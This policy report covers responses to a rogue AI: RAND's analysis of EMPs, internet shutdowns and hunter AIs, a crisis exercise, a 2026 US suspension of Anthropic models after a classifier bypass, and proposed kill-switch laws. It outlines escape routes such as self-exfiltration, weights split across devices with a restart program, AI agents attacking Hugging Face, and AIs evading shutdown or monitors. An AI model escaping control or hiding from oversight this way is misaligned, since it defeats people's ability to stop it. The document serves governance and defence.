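MAIM and Plan A may still depend on each other. Hendrycks and Khoja think the fear of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections, and the result could be a deal like Plan A. But a country that stayed outside the deal would not have switches in its data centres, so the members would have to fall back on espionage, sabotage or airstrikes to stop it.

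## Last-resort measures against an AI that has spread

Sabotage needs a target, such as a rival's data centre, but an AI that had copied itself onto computers around the world would have no single location to attack. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, considers three measures the United States could take alone and at short notice against such an AI: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would attack the rogue AI. None looks reliable, and the first two would do enormous damage.

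Vermeer assumes that officials have already made the hardest judgements and know that the AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and the US government. The paper concentrates on drastic measures because they could have global reach. It leaves out local ones, such as cutting power to a data centre, though Vermeer expects these to be critical in a real response. Vermeer told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

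### Why location matters

If a rogue AI runs only in data centres, people can find the buildings and switch off the machines. Barnett and colleagues describe this as relatively straightforward technically. It may still take some coordination because, as Vox points out, current models already run across several data centres. But the number of large data centres is limited, and each has an owner and a power supply.

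An AI that had spread to personal computers would be much harder to stop. It might run on a botnet, a network of computers hijacked without their owners' knowledge. Investigators could try to trace it through its internet addresses, but Barnett and colleagues think this could be effectively impossible. They are also unsure whether anyone could shut down the AI even after finding it.

The more copies of an AI there are, the harder it is to erase them all. If searchers have an independent 99% chance of finding and erasing each copy, the probability that they erase all n copies is 0.99^n, which is 90% for 10 copies, 37% for 100, and about 0.004% for 1,000. One surviving copy might be enough for the AI to spread again. Real copies would probably share weaknesses, so a method that found one might find most of the others, but a flaw in the method might also leave thousands undetected.

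Spreading out would have drawbacks for the AI too. The most capable models need far more computing power than a home computer has, so the AI might have to divide itself among many machines and run slowly. Gruetzemacher describes how it could hide this way by splitting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among ordinary devices before a shutdown. A small program would then monitor the news and restart the AI once the authorities relaxed. The restarted AI might be very slow, but it would be free and would have learned from its first attempt.

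The best time to act is therefore while the AI still depends on a few identifiable computers. Gruetzemacher calls this brief period the "self-exfiltration window". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. A last-resort measure is useful only while the loss is bounded, but officials might not agree to anything so destructive until the loss was nearly strict.

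### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The United States could try to destroy the hardware that a rogue AI runs on by detonating nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse. The first part of the pulse is very fast and creates high voltages in wires, which can destroy the electronics attached to them. A slower part can cause catastrophic damage to power grids.

Nobody knows how well this would work, and Vermeer thinks the only way to find out would be to set off a pulse. The pulse does more damage to equipment connected to long cables, and buildings block much of it. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field inside to about a tenth. Large data centres, which would probably be the main targets, may have good shielding of this kind. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help them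 survive.

The strongest part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area, about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. On Vermeer's estimates, covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be staggered to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that takes. An AI that survived the first few could move during the gaps.

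The pulse could still hurt the AI by cutting off its electricity, but people would lose electricity too, along with computers and communications they might need to fight what was left of the AI. Vermeer argues that the pulse would make sense only if it harmed the AI's plans more than it harmed humanity's ability to respond. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover before people did.

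Under the threshold rule, the less reliable the pulse is, the surer officials must be that the emergency is real. Suppose the pulse would do half as much harm as the AI. If the pulse had less than a 50% chance of stopping the AI, the threshold would be above 100%, so using the pulse would be worse on average than doing nothing, even if officials were certain that the emergency was real.

Other nuclear powers might also retaliate, because American warheads exploding over their territory would look like the start of a nuclear attack. To prevent this, the United States would have to explain its intentions and convince other governments, which removes much of the appeal of a measure that one country can use alone. If officials know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut power to those buildings or the surrounding region with far less harm. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable.

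### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies, but it would not erase those copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, which the United States could attempt together.

The first measure would disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of many separate networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems might also reverse the changes automatically, and a capable AI might find its own routes through smaller networks.

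The second would target the domain name system, which turns the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Targeting it is probably the easiest of the three measures for the United States to attempt, but many other computers keep copies of the addresses, so it might take a day for most lookups to fail. The AI could also store the numerical addresses and use them directly. As Vermeer says, the system solves "a human problem", so people might lose the internet while the AI went on using it.

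The third measure would physically disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 exchanges by one count, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling 10 to 20 of the busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain. Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible. Even trying to disconnect the exchanges would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

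Any of these methods could disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of power and water plants. The people trying to remove the AI would also have to organise their work without the internet.

Gruetzemacher is somewhat more optimistic, because a shutdown doesn't have to be complete to disrupt the AI. A partial shutdown could slow it down, though it would probably keep spreading. Even a few extra days could be very valuable if people have a way to find and erase the copies. Otherwise, they will have done themselves great harm and will face the same AI when they reconnect.

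### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release AI tools that spread from computer to computer as the rogue AI does. One version, an idea from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

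Both tools would need to be good at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks it's reasonable to assume that someone could build this ability into them, since the rogue AI would presumably have it. It's much less certain that the tools would win. A sophisticated AI might learn to remove the vermin faster than they could adapt.

The tools would also be hard to control. An off switch built into the vermin would let people remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI could find the switch and use it first. Vermeer treats the switch as optional because defeating the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards. Without a switch, a second program would be spreading across the world's computers, and people would have no reliable way to stop it.

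Restrictions that keep a hunter AI under human control could also handicap it, but it might have much more computing power than the rogue AI. Its operators could run it on entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many small devices. If capability depends mostly on computing power, a restricted hunter might still outperform the rogue AI. This advantage would be greatest against an AI that had already lost access to data centres.

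These tools would do less direct damage than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and Vermeer considers them more likely to work, though highly speculative. They would have to enter computers in other countries, whose governments might mistake them for an ordinary cyberattack. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for cleanup once people have contained the AI, because the tools cannot immediately cut off its power or network connections.

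Vermeer suggests combining the measures, with tool AI first, an internet shutdown next, and a pulse only if everything else fails. But the measures could interfere with each other. A hunter AI needs the internet to reach infected computers, and a pulse might destroy the data centres it runs on. Waiting for the tools to fail before disconnecting the internet would also give the rogue AI more time to spread.

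### A simulated crisis

Vermeer's scenario begins after officials have identified the threat, and identifying it may be the hardest part. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that starts earlier. RAND ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, in two-hour sessions. Participants played senior US national security officials on a committee that had to recommend a response to the president.

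In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and started to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

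Participants' responses in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

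The United States could hardly do all of these at once. If it wrongly blamed China, it might start a war with a country whose help it needed, while the AI continued to spread. If it wrongly blamed an AI, it might share sensitive information with the attacker. A capable AI might plant evidence that pointed to China.

Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents was a step of this kind. These steps are also fairly local, so a mistake would be less serious than with Vermeer's three options.

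Many participants doubted that the government could do much more. Every group questioned whether the United States could shut down connected machines on a large scale, and wanted a way to switch off only the most dangerous ones. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

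Participants also disagreed about what the public should do. In two of the exercises, some thought civilians might need to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

The exercise shows what officials might argue about, but it is weak evidence of how a real government would behave. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same session. The other participants were analysts. The exercise was also easier than a real crisis in one respect, because the organisers told everyone after a week who the attacker was, whereas real investigators might never be sure.

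Robot Insurgency is one of nine crisis scenarios in a RAND series, and Girven counts 52 runs in about a year. In IST's exercise on the same problem, *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference.

### What has to exist beforehand

All the groups in the RAND exercise wanted capabilities that would take time to build. The first is a way to recognise the emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on which warning signs mattered most, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended largely on AI companies' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in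 ordinary use, and people can modify openly released models without anyone watching.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detection. Developers should also set up and practise procedures for escalating an alarm. Governments should consider requiring companies to report incidents, and should protect employees who report risks. The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. If governments don't settle this, the most alarmed country may decide for everyone.

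Some governments have begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing doesn't give officials the means to respond, but it may make some agency responsible for acquiring them.

To switch off particular systems, officials would need to know where they are, know which companies control them, and have legal authority to order a shutdown. Some of the companies would be foreign. Participants in the RAND exercise suggested physical switches because a rogue AI might disable software switches. Some worried about security and civil rights, since anyone who gained control of the switches could turn off other people's machines.

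Officials would also need backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and a way to talk to each other if the AI had compromised ordinary communications. All the groups wanted to set up a back channel to China before a crisis. Vermeer also thinks that planning with other countries would make better options available. For example, many governments could act quickly within their own borders instead of one government acting globally alone.

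It may be easier to stop an AI from spreading than to track it down afterwards. Barnett and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks at cloud computing companies, online financial services and freelancing websites, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to get computing power, money and human help. Companies could also look for weaknesses in their software before an AI finds them. Governments don't need to hold most of these measures in reserve, because the measures also protect people from ordinary criminals and cause relatively little harm.

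Gruetzemacher proposes stronger physical limits. Robots would stop working unless they regularly received permission from a system under human control. Power plants would have shutdown controls that no hacker could bypass, and restarting them would require two people to be present. An automatic safety mechanism would disconnect the system if the mechanism failed. These measures would make it harder for an AI to stay in control, but a technical fault could also trigger them by mistake. For example, a failure in the permission system might stop delivery robots and hospital robots on the same day.

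A plan also has to cover how a shutdown ends. If officials restore power and networks while copies of the AI remain, it may spread again. Gruetzemacher writes that the surest solution would be to keep the old equipment disconnected and replace it, but doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. Officials might have to choose between reconnecting without being sure that every copy is gone and extending a shutdown that does more harm every day. The total harm from a shutdown is therefore hard to estimate in advance, and a plan that assumes the shutdown will last a weekend could greatly underestimate it.

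### Would plans make ill-judged use more likely?

Preparation would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, and it might deter a rogue AI, which Gruetzemacher expects would be less sure it could win. But it would also make leaders more willing to act on a false alarm, and plans can give them confidence in measures nobody has tested.

Gruetzemacher suggests, as one safeguard, waiting until the AI has done roughly as much damage as the shutdown would do. This would prevent many false alarms, because damage is easier to verify than a prediction. But waiting could be disastrous if the AI was spreading quietly, since it might be impossible to stop by the time it had done that much harm. Officials would not have to wait nearly as long before taking a milder measure, such as isolating a few data centres.

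Gruetzemacher also raises the possibility of a default rule for the most extreme shutdowns, under which operators might have to go ahead without further orders if nobody could reach the people in charge of infrastructure. This could help if an AI had cut off communications, but an ordinary cyberattack or a severe storm might also cut them off. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for measures this destructive because of the danger of false alarms, and the same objection applies to this rule.

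International plans involve a similar choice between speed and checks. Chatham House favours protocols that organisations can activate without waiting for consensus among states. Acting without consensus makes sense for sharing information or coordinating a response to a financial shock, but it would be much harder to justify for an internet shutdown, which would harm nearly every country.

But officials without a plan might do something worse. In the RAND exercise, participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. Some considered electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer's analysis gives strong reasons to reject. A good plan would include those reasons and milder measures to try first.

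The effect of planning for these measures probably depends on what the plan contains. If officials are ready to isolate one data centre, they have an alternative to cutting off a whole region. A detailed plan for a nuclear electromagnetic pulse has little benefit relative to its risks, and a foreign government that discovered it might take it for a first-strike plan. Studying the pulse's effects and publishing the reasons against using it would be safer than assigning warheads for it.

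There is no direct evidence on whether plans lead to more mistakes, but further exercises could provide some. Smith and colleagues intend to repeat Robot Insurgency and may give participants ready-made plans or better tools for identifying the attacker. Researchers could give plans to only some groups and compare how quickly each group turned to drastic measures. They would also need a version with a false alarm, because an AI had gone rogue in all four of the original runs.

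## The US order that suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026

Participants in the RAND exercise doubted that the US government could switch off AI systems on a large scale. But on 12 June 2026, the government cut off users worldwide from two frontier models in one evening by sending a letter to Anthropic, their developer. Officials cited the danger of misuse rather than loss of control, fearing that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of the models.

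### Three days on release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defence. Fable 5 was open to the public, but smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked dangerous.

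On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Digital Today, citing Politico, describes an emergency meeting that included the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff.

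Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the latest model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. Politico reported that officials asked Anthropic to act within 24 hours and that it refused. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

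### How an export rule became a shutdown

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. It did not tell the company to switch anything off. Commerce often tells companies by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that these letters usually concern chip sales to specific customers in China. US export law can also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees.

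The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Lutnick seems to have intended this. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a blog post by thezvi that is highly critical of the order, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account of a call that evening. In that account, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

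An export rule is an unreliable way to shut down an AI model. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify users' nationality. The rule would also do little against a loss of control, because it restricts who may use a model but doesn't stop the model from running on the company's own computers.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

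Lawyers disagree about whether these provisions apply. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers but not the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014, under which using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

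Commerce could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. Under export rules, sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export just because someone might, with enough work, reconstruct its source code. But *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

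The order's scope is harder to defend, because a rule about military intelligence in a few countries does not obviously justify requiring a licence for every Canadian or British user. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for such a requirement.

### Was the bypass a good enough trigger?

In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain how he reached that finding. Anthropic believed the reason was Amazon's report.

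Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the bypass had exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, had matched everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it gave Moussouris the report.

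Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the government's finding a factual basis. The public evidence supports the claim that Mythos 5 would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it gives much less support to the claim that this bypass put the model's hacking abilities in those hands.

A defender of the order could answer that a safeguard has failed even if the first thing to get past it is harmless. But thezvi proposes testing whether the bypass lets people use Fable 5 to solve real security problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models cannot.

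Every frontier model probably has some bypass, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent them all. If any bypass justifies a suspension, officials can suspend whichever frontier model they like. An administration official gave Axios a narrower rule, saying that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the level of Mythos. This would explain why the government acted against only one company, but developers had no published standard to check their models against.

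Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for scoring bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much more a bypass lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A government could use a high score as a trigger for intervening, but it would want its own testers to do the scoring because it might have to intervene against the companies drafting the scale.

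### Costs, and whether they were proportionate

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so most lost quality and convenience but not the whole service. Losing Mythos 5 was probably more serious, because security teams were using it to find weaknesses before attackers did. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

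Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access also weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the models they worked on. In response, some customers signed backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States, according to a security specialist quoted by thezvi. If that continues, a future US order will affect fewer users.

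A short suspension would have been much easier to justify than a long one. In an invented example, each day offline does 1 unit of harm, and there is a 10% chance that the bypass would lead to an attack that does 50. Leaving the models up would therefore do 5 units of harm on average. If two days of testing would settle whether the bypass was dangerous, and a repair would take another 14 days, suspending the models first would do 2 units of harm during testing and an average of 1.4 during the possible repair, or 3.4 in total. But if the bypass turned out not to be dangerous, every further day offline would do harm without preventing an attack.

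The real suspension lasted more than two weeks. Some of that time may have gone to checks that the government could trust more than the company's own. Even so, the example is a stronger argument for taking Fable 5 down on Friday night than for keeping it down for the rest of June.

The case for suspending Mythos 5 was weaker from the start, because its users already had the version with fewer safeguards. A way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new.

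### How access returned

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether Commerce had tested other models to the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the order, and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

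Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although the classifier also refused more harmless coding requests than before. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, report serious bypasses quickly, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Axios quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June as mentioning a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not give details.

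Much of this has little to do with the original bypass. The government used the suspension, or at least the talks that ended it, to gain more influence over future releases. That may be good policy, but it came out of a private negotiation in which the government could keep Anthropic's best products off the market.

The possibility of a lawsuit did little to offset this. thezvi thought Anthropic might win in court, but that suing would probably end its chances of a settlement. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so the courts may never decide whether he had the power to impose them.

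### Was speed a good enough reason?

Officials had a report from a large technology company about a model whose hacking abilities Anthropic itself had warned about. They could not know in one evening whether foreign services had found the same bypass. A successful attack on a bank or power grid might be impossible to undo, whereas Anthropic could restore the models later. Officials also said they had asked the company to act voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

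Some opponents of the order accept part of the case for it. thezvi thinks that the White House needs the power to take a model offline and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. thezvi also thinks Anthropic would have been wiser to comply while it argued. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

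Officials did not have such a process. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary cooperation on new models and said it was not imposing mandatory licensing. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" that policy, but thezvi notes that the voluntary testing programme was not due to start until 31 July. Anthropic's supporters add that the company had told the government about the release beforehand and heard no objection. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

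Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Some people therefore suspected that the order was a punishment. No public evidence proves this, but officials could not easily disprove it because there was no published standard.

The need for speed is a good reason for how officials acted on the first night, but it does not explain why they had set no standard for lifting the order or why they gave nobody outside the negotiation a role in reviewing it.

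US officials might also have asked more people that night. The five other companies' calls added little if they were passing on the same report. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards and could have given a second opinion. Instead, according to reports that thezvi quotes, Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption for British users and the administration refused. No government can consult every country whose citizens use a model before it acts in an emergency. But only the US government could readily order Anthropic to stop, so its misjudgment of the danger affected users everywhere.

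The order also changed what companies expect. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios, calling the result a "de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Fear of a shutdown can make developers more careful, but it can also lead them to seek favor with officials, which does not improve safety.

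### What "The Law of Stop" would require

Perez's article, *The Law of Stop*, begins with this episode and sets out what a legal power to stop an AI system requires. There must be a technical means of stopping the system, and the law must specify who may order a stop, what evidence justifies one, whose knowledge counts when experts disagree, and when the system may restart. By this standard, only the technical means was in place in June, and it was cruder than the order assumed because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans.

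Perez argues that such gaps are common. In a survey of forty AI laws, frameworks and other instruments, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. Two language models classified 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. When the harm was informational or economic, a stop was often technically possible but nobody had clear authority to order it. The 80% figure may overstate how often people fail to intervene, because incidents stopped early are less likely to reach a public database.

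Regulators can act quickly even under clear rules. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before anyone had established the cause, under a statute that allows emergency orders. It later published a list of the repairs and changes each aircraft needed before it could fly again. A government could similarly take a model offline at once and publish the conditions for its return. AI regulators would have a harder task, though, because the crashes were public, whereas the evidence against a model may be a demonstration that officials have good reason to keep secret.

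Courts may not be much of a check either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the ban with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this was not contempt of court.

Perez's proposal would require developers to keep a working way to stop their systems, let a public authority order infrastructure companies to cut off a system in an emergency, and give regulators access to the evidence. It also includes fallback measures in case the stop fails. Legislators have since proposed shutdown powers too.

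Perez's article describes the June order as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated, but both claims stopped being true when Bloomberg printed the letter. Perez also complains that the government never disclosed its specific security finding, which is still true.

Access returned in stages after a technical fix. Perez also praises this as a structured reopening that depended on evidence, which is too generous. Six days into the suspension, members of Congress were still asking what the conditions were, and the eventual terms included promises about models that Anthropic had not yet released. The aviation regulator listed what every airline had to do, but another AI company could not learn from the June settlement how to avoid or end a suspension.

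## Shutdown powers proposed in the United States and Britain

In June 2026, US officials used an export rule to take two of Anthropic's models offline, because no law let them order a shutdown directly. On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, proposed such a law, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. A kill switch here means a technical and legal capacity to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system on order. British politicians had already proposed shutdown powers in an amendment to a cyber security bill, but their government later rejected the amendment.

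### How the American bill would work

The bill would apply to a company that offers a large AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill exempts academic and other non-commercial providers. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then yearly.

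These conditions depend more on a company's sales than on the danger its models pose. The bill would not cover a laboratory with a very capable model but no customers, or a company in its first year of large sales.

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists throttling among these abilities. Under the bill, however, the Secretary would only have to consider requiring throttling, along with other milder measures such as disabling a single capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

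A company that had published a model's weights could not meet this duty for copies running on other people's computers. The bill leaves the problem to the Secretary, who must consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions.

To order a shutdown, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could block the order. The Secretary would also have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning one of the following:

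- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

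The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls this bar high, "at least on paper". It is high for deaths and damage, but the other three conditions don't require a minimum level of harm. An AI customer-service agent that hid one mistaken refund from its monitoring software would meet the third. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident.

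In another way the trigger is narrower than its supporters suggest. The press release describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the Secretary could act only after an incident. If officials learned that a model could help someone build a weapon, they could not use the bill to stop it until an incident occurred. The bill also might not cover the problems behind the June suspension, although its sponsors present it as an answer to them. A user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards does not clearly cause any of the four incidents, so officials might have to rely on export law again.

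A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow the government to intervene earlier. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This could stop a dangerous model before it did harm, but officials would have to predict the catastrophe, and a court would find a predicted catastrophe harder to verify than one that had already happened. If Congress passed both bills, two departments could each order a stop independently. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, adding a second independent actor raises the chance of a mistaken action from 16% to 29%.

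### What happens after an order

A company that received an order under the Kill Switch Act would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection.

The company could petition the Secretary to reconsider the order, but it would have to file within 48 hours of receiving it and obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days of the filing, the petition would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

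The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. A company could again have to negotiate to come back online without knowing what would be enough, which was one of the worst features of the June suspension.

Fines would run up to $2 million a day for general violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which include a duty to obey an order. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum emergency fine would be about fifteen times its daily revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it would be about 15% of daily revenue. The largest developers might be able to afford to defy an order for a while, though the Attorney General could also sue to make them comply.

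### Testing the bill on the Hugging Face attack

The draft of the bill on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. The drafters had probably settled most of the wording before they knew about the attack, which may be why the bill fits it so poorly. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless called the bill a direct response to the attack, and a critical article, Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), reported concerns that it was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

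OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 puts the attack at 11 to 13 July and says that the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Had the bill already been law, events might have gone as follows:

| Date | What happened | What the bill would have added |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, because officials did not know which company to order |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | Still nothing, for the same reason |
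| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | A 15-day period for reporting it to the government |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | An order, if the incident counted |
| 4 August | – | The last day for OpenAI's report |

An order would have come at least a week after the attack ended. OpenAI also disclosed the attack publicly two weeks before the bill would have required it to notify the government.

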